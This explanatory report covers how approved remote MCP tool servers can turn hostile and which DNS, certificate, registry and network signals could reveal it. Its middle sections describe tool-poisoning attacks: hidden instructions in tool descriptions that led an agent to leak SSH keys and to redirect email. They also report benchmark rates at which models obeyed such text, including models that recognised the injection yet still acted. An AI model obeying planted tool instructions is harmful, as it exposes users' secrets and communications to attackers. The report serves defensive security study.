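# Detecting compromised remote tool servers by watching their addresses, DNS records, tool lists and behaviour

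## How does an AI agent use a tool server run by someone else?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model writes text and chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. To take an action, the model outputs the name of a tool and some inputs, and ordinary software runs the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic created, is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools. The program that offers the tools is called a tool server, and it often belongs to neither the user nor the maker of the AI application.

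By July 2026 the directory for Anthropic's assistant Claude listed more than 950 of these servers, and millions of people used them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

A user typically approves a server once, and the agent may keep calling it for months. In that time the owner can rewrite the server, sell it, or lose control of it to an intruder. Following a single call from start to finish helps show which of these changes an outsider could notice.

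A tool server is local if it runs on the user's own machine and remote if it runs on someone else's. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture overview (2026), the AI application creates one client for each server to hold the connection and obtain the tools. A local server typically has a single client, while a remote one has many. The bigger difference for security is that the user of a local server has the program on disk and can read it, copy it, or decline an update. The user of a remote server has only its address and can't do any of these things.

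The official Model Context Protocol tutorial builds a small weather server, which we use as a running example. Its two tools are `get_alerts`, which takes a US state, and `get_forecast`, which takes a latitude and a longitude. The tutorial runs the server locally, but in this example a small company, Example Weather, hosts the same program at `https://weather.example.com/mcp` for public use.

### Adding the server

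Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that a user adds a remote server to Claude by typing a name for it, pasting its web address and choosing how to sign in. The name is only a label, so the address, or endpoint, is what identifies the server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the endpoint is a single URL to which the client sends every message. If that URL is on a domain that matches a listing in Anthropic's directory, Claude shows the server under that service's name and logo instead of a "Custom" label.

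Claude connects to the remote tool server from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user is working in the desktop app. Someone watching the firewall on the user's laptop would therefore see traffic to Anthropic but none to `weather.example.com`.

The user might have found the address in a registry, a public directory that maps a server's name to its packages or endpoints. The official registry, still in preview, ties each name to a GitHub account or a domain that the publisher has proved to control, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. An entry called `com.example/weather` thus comes from someone who controls `example.com`. But the registry does not check that the publisher controls the remote URL, and Model Context Protocol's *remote servers* states that several publishers may list the same URL under different names.

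The registry also does not scan servers for malicious code. It leaves that to downstream marketplaces and to the package registries that host downloadable software, but a server that exists only as a URL has no package to scan.

Nobody can edit a published version of a registry entry. To change an entry, the publisher submits a new version, according to the Model Context Protocol registry's FAQ. For a remote server, this fixes only the text of the address, and whatever responds at that address can still change.

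### From a hostname to a machine

The address of the weather server contains a hostname, `weather.example.com`, and a path, `/mcp`. Machines on the internet find each other by IP address, a number such as 192.0.2.1, so something has to turn the hostname into a number. That is the job of the Domain Name System (DNS), a database spread over many name servers, whose basic design Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain Concepts and Facilities*, laid down. Its entries are records, each with a name, a time to live, a type and some data. For the weather server they might look like this:

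```
example.com.                  86400  NS     ns1.dns-provider.example.
weather.example.com.           3600  CNAME  weather-app.hosting.example.
weather-app.hosting.example.     60  A      192.0.2.1
```

The NS record names a server that holds the authoritative data for `example.com`. The CNAME record makes `weather.example.com` an alias for a name at a hosting company, and the lookup starts again from there. The A record finally gives the IP address. (An AAAA record, as DNSimple's *DNS Glossary* defines it, does the same for the newer and longer IPv6 addresses.)

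The number in the second column is the time to live, in seconds. It limits how long a resolver, the software that looks up names for the client, may keep an answer before looking up the name again. Mockapetris thought it should be on the order of days for a typical host, and advised administrators to shorten it before a planned move and restore it afterwards. At 60 seconds, as in this example, resolvers would pick up a new IP address within about a minute of the hosting company entering it.

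Several parties can therefore redirect the weather server without telling the user. Example Weather can edit the CNAME record to point the name at another host, and the hosting company can edit the A record. Anyone who can replace the NS records can substitute a whole new set of data for the domain. DNS was designed so that an organization that controls its own part of the name space can, in Mockapetris's words, "unilaterally change the data" in it.

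Once the client has an IP address, it connects and uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind `https` addresses, to check that it has reached the right place. The server presents a certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority ties a hostname to a cryptographic key. The connection goes ahead if the hostname matches, the signature is valid and the server can prove that it holds the key.

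Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that automates the issuing of certificates, requires applicants to prove that they control the domain before it accepts their request, according to its page *How It Works*. In the most common form of proof, described in its *Challenge Types*, Let's Encrypt gives the applicant's software a token, and the software places it in a file on the web server at that domain.

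The certificate is evidence that somebody controlled the hostname on the day it was issued. It is good protection against an eavesdropper or a network impostor who has no control over the name, but much weaker protection against someone who has taken over the DNS records. That person can point `weather.example.com` at their own machine, put the validation file there and usually obtain a genuine certificate. The client's check still succeeds, without any warning.

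### The tool list

The client now asks the server what it offers, with a request named `tools/list`. The reply is the tool list, a set of tool definitions. For the forecast tool the definition looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get weather forecast for a location.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "latitude":  { "type": "number" },
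      "longitude": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["latitude", "longitude"]
  }
}
```

The input schema specifies the tool's inputs and their types. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. The server's operator writes all of this, so the tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule helps little when it is unclear whether a trusted server still deserves that trust.

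The AI application combines the tool definitions from all connected servers and puts them into the model's context, the text that the model processes before it responds. A tool's description therefore directly influences what the model does, such as using `get_forecast` to answer a question about rain. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions to the model in a definition, which is called tool poisoning.

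Definitions can also change for harmless reasons. The tutorial has the weather server in several programming languages, and the versions differ. The description of `get_alerts` includes "for a US state" in Python but only "for a state" in TypeScript. Only the TypeScript version restricts latitude to between −90 and 90. If Example Weather's programmers switched from one language to the other, both definitions would change even though nothing was wrong.

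The specification allows a server's tool list to change over time and to vary with the requester's permissions, so two customers of the same honest server can receive different lists.

### The call

Say the user asks whether it will rain in Seattle tomorrow. The model selects `get_forecast` and fills in a latitude of 47.6 and a longitude of −122.3. The client sends the tool name and coordinates to the server in a `tools/call` request. It also puts the tool name in a header, so that a gateway (a proxy between clients and tool servers) can identify the tool without parsing the message body.

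Many servers also require an access token, a string showing that the user has granted the client access. A server that reads someone's mail would need one, but a free weather service might not. An authorization server issues the token, after the user signs in if necessary. That server may belong to the tool server's operator or to a separate company, according to the authorization chapter of the Model Context Protocol. Under the protocol's authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the client includes the token in every HTTP request.

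The security requirements of the Model Context Protocol (2026) limit where a stolen token can be used. A client requesting a token must state which server it is for, and if the authorization server supports this, the token is valid only for that server. A token for the weather server should then not work at the mail server. But the client identifies the server by its address, so if a different machine starts answering at `weather.example.com`, the client will send it the user's token with the next call.

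Then the server runs its code. In the tutorial's Python version, `get_forecast` makes two requests to the US National Weather Service, one to find the forecast area for the coordinates and one to fetch the forecast. It formats the next five periods as text and returns them. The client passes the text to the model, which writes that Seattle will be wet.

We know all of that only because the tutorial prints the source code. With the hosted version, the client has only the coordinates it sends and the text it receives. Example Weather could be storing every location its users ask about, or fetching its forecasts from somewhere else, and the reply might be identical.

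Before the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, a client and a server began with a handshake and could then keep a session that linked their requests. The revision removed both, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so each request is now self-contained and any of the operator's machines can answer it. It is still the current revision, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next.

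### What the user approved

The user in this example has approved a name, an address and the tool list as it stood at the time of approval. The address is the most firmly fixed of the three because Claude has no way to edit it for a custom server. A user who wants a different address must remove the server and add it again. Almost everything behind the address can change while the user's settings stay the same.

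| What changes | Who can change it | What still looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| DNS records | Example Weather, its DNS provider, its hosting company, or an intruder in one of their accounts | Name and address |
| TLS certificate | Whoever controls the hostname | Name and address; the client's check succeeds |
| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the server | Name, address, possibly every DNS record |
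| Code behind the tools | Whoever runs the server | Name, address, DNS records, tool definitions |
| Ownership of the company | Its owners, by selling | Everything, on the day of the sale |

Asking users to approve each call gives limited protection. The specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the inputs before sending them. But Claude offers an "Allow always" button, and in its research mode it can call tools without asking each time. Even a user who reads every prompt sees only the tool's name and inputs (two numbers in the weather example), which would be the same whether or not the server was compromised.

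The user may not be consulted when a tool list changes, either. In the Model Context Protocol's own walkthrough, a client that is notified of a change fetches the new list and immediately updates what the model can use, with no step at which a person compares the two versions. Anthropic warns users that developers may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly, and its *Third party connectors with remote MCP* advises them to monitor for such changes, but it doesn't explain how users who mostly see finished answers can do this.

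Software could do some of this monitoring, because DNS answers are public, the client receives the tool list, and the request and reply of every call can be logged. But honest companies also change hosts, renew certificates and rewrite tool descriptions, so a change alone is weak evidence of compromise. Which outside signs could a user rely on to detect that the server behind an approved address is no longer the same?

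## How can an approved tool server turn hostile?

The signs to look for depend on who has gained control and what they control. The owner can change the server on purpose. An outsider can steal an account, register a lapsed domain, hijack DNS, alter a registry entry, slip code into a library the server uses, or exploit a flaw in the server itself.

### The owner changes the server

Whoever runs a server can replace its code or its tool definitions without asking its users. In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer coined the term "tool poisoning" and described an "MCP rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. The phrase "rug pull" comes from cryptocurrency, where promoters sometimes collect investors' money and vanish. The term also covers harmful changes to the code behind a tool.

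The blogger Willison (2025) quoted a writer who imagined a tool that looks safe on the first day but by the seventh day has diverted the user's API keys (the passwords that programs use) to an attacker.

The clearest real case is postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email that users downloaded from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, and ran themselves. In version 1.0.16, the developer added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at giftshop.club, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*. The copies included password resets, invoices and internal memos. The security company Koi noticed because its scanning software flagged a change in the package's behaviour.

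The developer deleted the package from npm immediately after Koi contacted him, according to Koi's account in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. The deletion did not affect copies that people had already installed.

The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi estimated 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of about 1,643 before removal. If both numbers are right, most of the downloads fell within little more than a week in September 2025, which seems inconsistent with Techzine's statement that the backdoor forwarded email "for months". The number of downloads also doesn't equal the number of users, because automated systems download packages too.

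The postmark-mcp attack was real, but it was not on a remote server, so Koi could obtain version 1.0.16 and examine it. If the owner of a hosted email server added the same line of code, outsiders would have no new version to download. The tool's description wouldn't need to change either, because the extra recipient is in the code.

### Someone steals an account

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can publish code under the maintainer's name. If the hosting company deploys new code automatically, the attacker's version may be running minutes later. Stealing the hosting account lets the attacker replace the program directly, read the secrets stored on the machine and watch requests arrive, all without changing the address that users approved.

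One hosting account can cover many servers. According to the security company GitGuardian, the registry Smithery, for example, also hosts remote servers for developers. In October 2025 GitGuardian disclosed a flaw that had given its researchers access to thousands of these servers.

The flaw was in how Smithery prepared a server for hosting. Smithery took a developer's code from GitHub and built it into a Docker image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The `dockerBuildPath` setting controlled where the build took place. According to Plushcap, Smithery didn't restrict that value properly, so an outsider could use it to reach files elsewhere on the build machine.

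One of those files held an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's machines. The token was meant to give access to stored Docker images, but it also gave control over the machines. According to HEAL Security, which reposted GitGuardian's findings, the token reached 3,243 apps, most of them tool servers. The researchers ran a command on one machine and confirmed that they had full administrator rights. They also captured traffic to a server and found an API key that a client had sent in a web address.

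Smithery quickly fixed the flaw, which affected remote servers, after GitGuardian reported it privately, and OffSeq's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* lists no known exploitation. If a criminal had found the token first, thousands of servers belonging to unrelated developers could have turned hostile on the same day, without any of those developers making a mistake.

### Someone else gets the domain

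A company pays a registrar, a business that sells and manages domain registrations, to register its domain for a fixed period at a time. If Example Weather stopped paying, its registration of `example.com` would eventually lapse and anybody could buy the domain.

The buyer could point `weather.example.com` at their own machine and obtain a genuine certificate for it. Every client that still had the address would start sending its requests there. The buyer would get none of the old server's code or stored data, but could easily copy a public tool list. The tokens that clients sent might be worthless if the original service had closed, but the inputs could still be valuable. The buyer would also be writing text that goes straight into the model's context. They could presumably also pass the official registry's test for publishing under `com.example`, since it checks only who controls the domain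 today.

Hijacking is different because the legitimate server is still running. An attacker might steal the password to Example Weather's account at its DNS provider and edit the records there. An attacker with access to the registrar account could do even more by replacing the NS records and moving the whole domain to another DNS provider.

If the original server is still available, the hijacker can forward requests to it instead of imitating it. They can copy the token and inputs from each request, pass the request on and return the real answer, so the user still gets a correct forecast for Seattle. After an hour, the hijacker can restore the old DNS records and keep any tokens that are still valid.

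### A registry entry points to a new host

The official registry doesn't check who controls the web address in an entry, so an attacker who takes over a publisher's GitHub account can submit a new version of the entry with a different address. The real server, its domain and its DNS records don't change.

This lets the thief change only the address that future lookups return. New users who look up the weather server would get the wrong address, and so would any client software that refreshes its addresses from the registry. Someone who pasted the old address into Claude last month would keep using the real server. A client that stores only the registry name of the server a user approved is therefore much more exposed than one that stores the address.

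### A library goes bad

Almost every tool server relies on libraries, packages of code that other people wrote. An attacker who can publish a malicious version of a library only has to wait for the server's owner to install it in a routine update. The attacker's code then runs with the same rights as the rest of the server, so it can read tokens and inputs and alter replies, possibly without the owner knowing.

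The official software kits for MCP are an obvious target because so many servers depend on them. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five security notices that the MCP project published about its TypeScript kit on 20 October 2026. The flaws were programming mistakes, not deliberate tampering, but they give an idea of what a bad library can do. One could deliver one client's answers to a different client. Another made servers accept tokens issued for other services, although a token should work only at the server it was meant for.

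The five flaws affected servers reachable over HTTP, as remote servers are, but did not affect purely local ones. To fix three of them, operators had to change their own code or settings as well as install the update. A user of a remote server cannot check whether the operator made those changes.

### An intruder exploits a flaw in the server

Sometimes an approved server already has a vulnerability, so nobody has to steal a password or poison anything. Two cases illustrate such flaws, although neither was an attack. Akamai reviewed about 300 official tool servers with an automated tool and found vulnerabilities in those of three widely used projects: Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba RDS. In June 2025 the project-management company Asana discovered that a bug in its server could show one organisation's data to another, according to AuthZed's timeline of incidents.

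In the breach of Mittwald, a German web host, attackers targeted a remote tool server in everyday use. Customers could connect an AI assistant to the server to manage their websites through mStudio, Mittwald's control panel. The managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline on 7 November 2026, which *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) retells in English.

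The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October. From 23 October they behaved like an ordinary customer, opening test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October they registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour only on 4 November, then locked the attacker's first account and switched off the tool server. Mittwald later counted 56 compromised customer projects.

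The attacker took session tokens from the server, the strings that keep a customer logged in. Whoever holds a token needs neither the password nor the second factor, because the login has already happened. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach. Mittwald has since revoked all of them. It advised anyone who had used the tool server after 27 October to assume a compromise and to look for SSH users (accounts for remote login) that they hadn't created, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026).

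As of 13 November, the tool server was still offline, and Mittwald had not disclosed what the flaw was or whether it lay in the company's own code or in an MCP library. Meyer believes that the attacker used AI, because some steps followed each other within seconds, but ordinary scripts are fast too. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company gave no other evidence.

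Mittwald took eight days to notice the attack, even with its own logs and full access to its machines. A customer watching from outside had far less information. The attacker did not need to deceive the customer's AI assistant, because the stolen tokens worked directly on mStudio.

### Has anyone confirmed a rug pull on a remote server?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of an owner turning a production remote server against people who had already approved it. The developer of postmark-mcp turned against existing users, but through a package that ran on their own machines. The Mittwald attacker was an outsider, and neither KIberblick nor Martin mentions any change to the server's tools.

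The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A remote server's old tool list survives outside the operator's systems only if somebody saved it, and outsiders probably never had the old code. An owner could therefore turn a server hostile for a day, change it back, and leave no evidence that would let a researcher confirm it later.

### Why changed text alone can do harm

A change to a tool's description can be dangerous, even though it may look harmless compared with stolen tokens or altered code. The model reads the description before it acts, and it may treat an instruction there as part of how the tool works.

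Researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated this on Cursor, a coding assistant. They wrote a tool that adds two numbers and gave it an extra input called `sidenote`. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read two files, one holding credentials for other tool servers and the other a private SSH key, and to put the contents in `sidenote`. They also instructed it to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

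In another experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule that all email had to go to a certain address to avoid technical problems. When the user asked for an email to someone else, the agent sent it to the attacker without ever calling the malicious tool. If the malicious server were the weather server after a rug pull, a log of the agent's actions would show only the trusted email tool sending an email.

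*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure how often poisoned tool definitions work, using 45 real tool servers with 353 tools. The researchers built 1,348 test cases with help from language models (the paper's counts by type of attack add up to 1,497, without explanation). In each case, they gave the model an ordinary request, such as creating a file, and put a poisoned definition in its prompt alongside the server's genuine tools. An attack succeeded if the model used a genuine tool to follow the poisoned definition's instructions.

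The wording of a tool's description strongly affected whether the attack worked. An effective description contained a trigger ("before any file operation"), a harmful action and a plausible reason for it, such as a security check. The researchers also tried instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides attacks in the results of tool calls. These contained the harmful action but no trigger, and against one small model they worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-built instructions.

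Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and counted these as 20 "agents". Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the highest rate for any model. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, altered one input of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases.

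The researchers concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. With reasoning switched on, the rate at which attacks succeeded against Qwen3-32b rose from 23.7% to 58.5%.

These rates measure what the models tried to do, since the benchmark checked the calls they wrote and not any resulting damage. The rates are also too low in one respect, because the researchers scored an attack as a failure if the model was misled by the description but called the poisoned tool itself, which is less stealthy. Such cases made up 18.9% of the failures.

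### What newer models do

The best newer models resist far better. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios and real tools. They ran each model through up to 12 frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. A folder contained a planted secret, and a separate server recorded whether anything reached the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result, but the models differed enormously:

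| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, whereas the 2025 models almost never refused. But newer models aren't always safer, as Mistral's two large models show. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

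The frameworks made little difference to whether attacks succeeded. None checked the content of tool descriptions, and in nine of the twelve, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, mainly because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block some of the attacks.

The drop from 36.5% in 2025 to 22.9% in 2026 is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the two studies used different attacks, requests and definitions of success. Those differences may matter as much as any improvement in the models. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both studies, had a success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later test. Comparisons between models within the 2026 study are more reliable.

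That study also counts outcomes of varying severity as successes. The planted secret reached the recording server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of those with a result. This figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 other runs the model sent the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server itself. The experiment only logged these calls, but a real attacker running that server would have received whatever they contained.

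*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on attacks through tools that web pages offer to agents in a browser. Five of the attacks relied purely on the wording of a tool's description. For three of these, average success was 13 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer models, a relative drop of roughly a fifth to a half. It did not change for the other two, one of which had never worked. The drop was larger in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, where the success rate against each of Anthropic's newer models was less than a sixth of the rate against its older ones.

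All of these studies used fixed attack texts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were generic and not optimised against a particular defence. The owner of a remote server can instead test wordings on the same models their users have, put the best one in the live tool list, and replace it when it stops working.

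## What do changes of IP address and DNS records reveal?

Anyone can look up a server's DNS records, domain registration and certificates without the operator's help. A monitor can store these on the day a user approves the weather server, then check them for changes every few minutes. The address matters because MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, point out that clients trust a server purely by its URL or local path.

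Some changes are much harder to explain innocently than others. The signals below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, based on a judgement of how often an honest operator would cause each one.

### A new hostname in the registry entry

The monitor downloads the server's registry entry and compares the hostname in it with the stored one. A new hostname could mean that an attacker has gained access to the publisher's GitHub account, or that the publisher has rebranded or moved to a hosting platform that supplies its own hostnames.

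A move to `mcp.example.com` is a fairly minor concern, since whoever controls `example.com` controls both names. If the new host is on a different domain, the client can treat it as a new server and ask the user to approve it, without having to work out whether the change is hostile.

An unchanged registry entry can also be dangerous if the owner has abandoned the address it lists. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports a similar problem with GitHub accounts, where 212 of 1,379 invalid server links belonged to accounts that anyone could register again.

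### Changed name servers

The monitor should query the `.com` name servers directly for NS records, because an ordinary resolver may keep an old answer, for up to a day in the weather server's case.

An attacker in the owner's registrar account can change the name servers and can usually also authorise a transfer to another registrar. DNSSEC, which adds cryptographic signatures to DNS answers, is little help against this attack because the attacker can usually replace its keys too.

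van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026), in *Domijn*, tested ten popular sellers of Dutch `.nl` domains by registering domains of their own. The basic security was relatively good, but the sellers fell short on two-factor login. Eight of the ten put the customer's email address in the public registration data, and five of those eight used the same address as the login name by default.

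A domain's name servers can change before its IP address does, which gives a monitor some warning. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two hijacks in May 2024 that it thinks one group carried out. At a large US utility management company, the name servers changed hours before the IP address did. At a large internet provider, the gap was only minutes.

Legitimate owners change name servers when they switch DNS providers, and sometimes when they clean up after an attack. In January 2024, hijackers pointed a Hungarian political party's domain at a fake Microsoft login page. The domain's operators later moved it to different name servers, probably to repair the damage, and a monitor would have raised a second alarm.

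The monitor should also store the IP addresses of the name servers. When hijackers took over `uts.ac.id`, the domain of an Indonesian university, the names of the original name servers stayed the same but resolved to the hijackers' machine. An attacker who has broken into the DNS provider account can leave the name servers unchanged and edit the other records.

### A changed CNAME record

An ordinary DNS lookup returns the CNAME record. An intruder with access to the DNS account can point this alias at a host they control or replace it with an IP address.

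Example Weather would also change this record if it moved to another hosting company or started using a content delivery network (CDN), a set of machines in many places that answer requests for a site. Companies probably do this more often than they change DNS providers, so a new CNAME is weaker evidence than new name servers.

A CNAME record can become dangerous without changing. If Example Weather closes its hosting account without deleting the record, a stranger may be able to claim `weather-app.hosting.example` at the hosting company and receive Example Weather's traffic. A monitor has to follow the whole CNAME chain down to the IP address to have a chance of noticing.

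### A lapsed or newly registered domain

A domain's registration data are public through RDAP, the protocol that succeeded WHOIS. They normally include the dates the registration began and will expire, so a monitor can warn users before a domain lapses.

The start date is also useful after approval. Renewing a domain does not normally reset it, so if the date is later than the user's approval, the old registration must have ended and somebody must have registered the domain again. That could be the original owner, who forgot to renew, but it deserves an alarm as serious as the one for new name servers. Selling a domain while it is still registered does not normally reset the date either, so this check would usually miss a sale.

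OX Security measured how many listed tool servers have this problem. According to *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by its research lead, the company found 5,095 unique hostnames in 15,465 listings from public registries. Of these hostnames, 2.3% (roughly 117) no longer resolved. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

OX's article gives five registries as the survey's sources, but Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three: the official registry, Cline's marketplace and GitHub's registry.

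A name that stops resolving usually has a more ordinary cause than an attack, because many public tool servers are short-lived. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 41.6% of those found in one scan were unreachable about three days later. The six expired domains are a small share of the total, but an attacker could take one over without hacking anything.

Other systems that tie names to domains have had the same problem for longer. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) studied links that remain after the domain registration they depend on ends. One case was Maven Central, a repository of Java software that, like the official MCP registry, lets the owner of `example.com` publish under `com.example`.

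About 15% of Maven Central's namespaces depended on a domain registration that had since ended. In 214 of them, somebody had published software after the domain was registered again. An attacker could publish malicious software this way, though the finding doesn't prove that anyone did. The only system in the study with no remaining links to ended registrations checked the DNS record every time someone used the name.

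### An unexpected certificate

Major browsers trust only certificate authorities that record the certificates they issue in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. A monitor can search these logs for certificates issued for `weather.example.com` through a free service such as crt.sh.

A hijacker needs a certificate, or the client will refuse to connect. A hijacker who controls the DNS records can usually get one by passing the certificate authority's check.

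*Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* (Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues, 2022) identified 41 hijacked domains and found a suspicious certificate for 40 of them. Two certificate authorities had issued these certificates: Let's Encrypt issued 28 and Comodo issued 12. All were genuine certificates that browsers accepted.

According to Unit 42, criminals used this method against a major Brazilian bank in October 2016. They broke into the bank's DNS provider and controlled 36 of the bank's domains for about five hours. They obtained certificates from Let's Encrypt, so the fake pages where customers typed their passwords appeared to have a secure connection.

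Internet censorship researchers treat a valid certificate as good evidence that a DNS answer is real, and *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes a method based on this. The method makes sense against a censor who falsifies answers in transit and can't obtain a certificate for the site, but it fails against a hijacker who has changed the real records.

Most new certificates are legitimate. Free ones typically last about three months, so even a server that never changes will appear in the logs several times a year. A certificate is worth investigating if it comes from an authority the domain has never used, arrives well before the old one expires, or follows a change in the DNS records.

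In one hijack that Akiwate and colleagues identified, the target was the mail server at `kyvernisi.gr`, a Greek government domain, which had a certificate from DigiCert. In April 2019, a Let's Encrypt certificate for the same name appeared in one weekly scan, on a machine in the Netherlands. If the weather server already used Let's Encrypt, a hijacker's Let's Encrypt certificate would stand out only by its timing.

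The certificate log keeps its entries, which gives it an important advantage over DNS. A hijacker can restore the DNS records after an hour, but a monitor that searches the log the next morning will still find the certificate.

A former owner of the domain may not need a new certificate, however, because the old one remains valid until it expires or the authority revokes it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found more than 192,000 certificates still in use on servers months after their domains' registrations ended. About 7,300 of them were still in use after someone registered the domain again.

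### A new network operator or country

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks called autonomous systems, each with its own number. Public routing data link an IP address to one of these networks, and commercial databases estimate the address's country. A monitor can look up both whenever the server's hostname resolves to a new address.

Hijackers usually rent a machine from a hosting company, often a company the victim has never used. A research centre's domain, `c-sharp.in`, had resolved to the same US address since 2014. In April 2024, Unit 42 detected that it had begun to resolve to an address in Singapore that served an illegal gambling site.

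Legitimate companies also change networks, most often because they adopt a cloud service or switch hosts. Akiwate and colleagues tracked 22 million domains and found that nearly 3% showed a lasting move or expansion of this kind, which they classed as benign.

A server's country means little by itself, but a sudden change of country is suspicious, such as when a German company's server moves from Germany to Singapore. In OX's survey, 15.6% of hostnames resolved to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This may matter to a company that has to keep its data in one country.

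OX recognises that an operator could start on a US address and later send traffic elsewhere. Its article recommends vetting, code signing and checks on a server's origin, but neither it nor Muncaster's account of the full report mentions live monitoring of addresses, DNS records or tools.

For some servers, knowing who operates the network reveals nothing about the machine. OX found that 0.45% of hostnames, about 23, sent their traffic through consumer tunnelling services, mainly ngrok. These services give a public address to a program on someone's personal computer. The address belongs to the tunnelling company, so the program could move to a different computer without any change in the DNS records.

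### A new IP address at the same operator

An uncompromised server's IP address can change many times a day. Cloud companies use load balancers to spread requests over several machines, and add or remove addresses as demand changes. CDNs return different addresses to users in different places so that each user reaches a nearby machine. Monitors in Paris and Tokyo could therefore look up the same hostname at the same moment and get different addresses.

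Raising an alarm for every new address would therefore be useless for many servers. A monitor can instead record the network operator of every address it sees, and raise an alarm only when an address belongs to an operator it has not seen before. It should group networks by company, because large companies have several. Amazon, for instance, uses both AS16509 and AS14618 for its cloud.

On 28 April 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys could see 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 IP addresses, according to its *MCP Servers on the Internet*. The two Amazon networks hosted 22.4% of them. A monitor that treated the two networks as separate operators would raise false alarms about one of the most popular hosts.

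An IP address doesn't identify a server, either. Censys found two or more MCP services on 21.4% of the addresses, and 177 on a single one. The busiest addresses appeared to belong to proxies that pass requests to many other machines, which can change without any outside sign. 38.5% of the services could be reached only by hostname, so a monitor that connects to the bare address would not find them.

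Comparing operators can miss a hijack, because a hijacker can rent a machine from the victim's own hosting company. In the hijacks that Akiwate and colleagues found, attackers used DigitalOcean most often, against 15 of the 41 domains. Censys counted 435 MCP services on the same network. If a hijacker moved one of those to another DigitalOcean machine, the new address would not trigger an alert, because the operator would be the same.

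### How researchers found past hijacks

Nobody seems to have published a test of these signals on hijacked tool servers. The best evidence comes from a study by Akiwate and colleagues, who looked for hijacks of mail servers and other services that handle passwords. They reasoned that a short DNS change is easy to miss, but that the attacker also has to set up a machine with a valid certificate for the victim's name. That machine often stays online longer than the DNS change lasts.

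The study started with weekly scans of the whole IPv4 internet from January 2017 to March 2021, which recorded the certificate each machine presented. It grouped each domain's machines by network and drew up a timeline for each six-month period. Most domains (96.5%) were stable. The cases of interest, about 0.13%, had a stable set of machines plus another on a different network that disappeared within three months.

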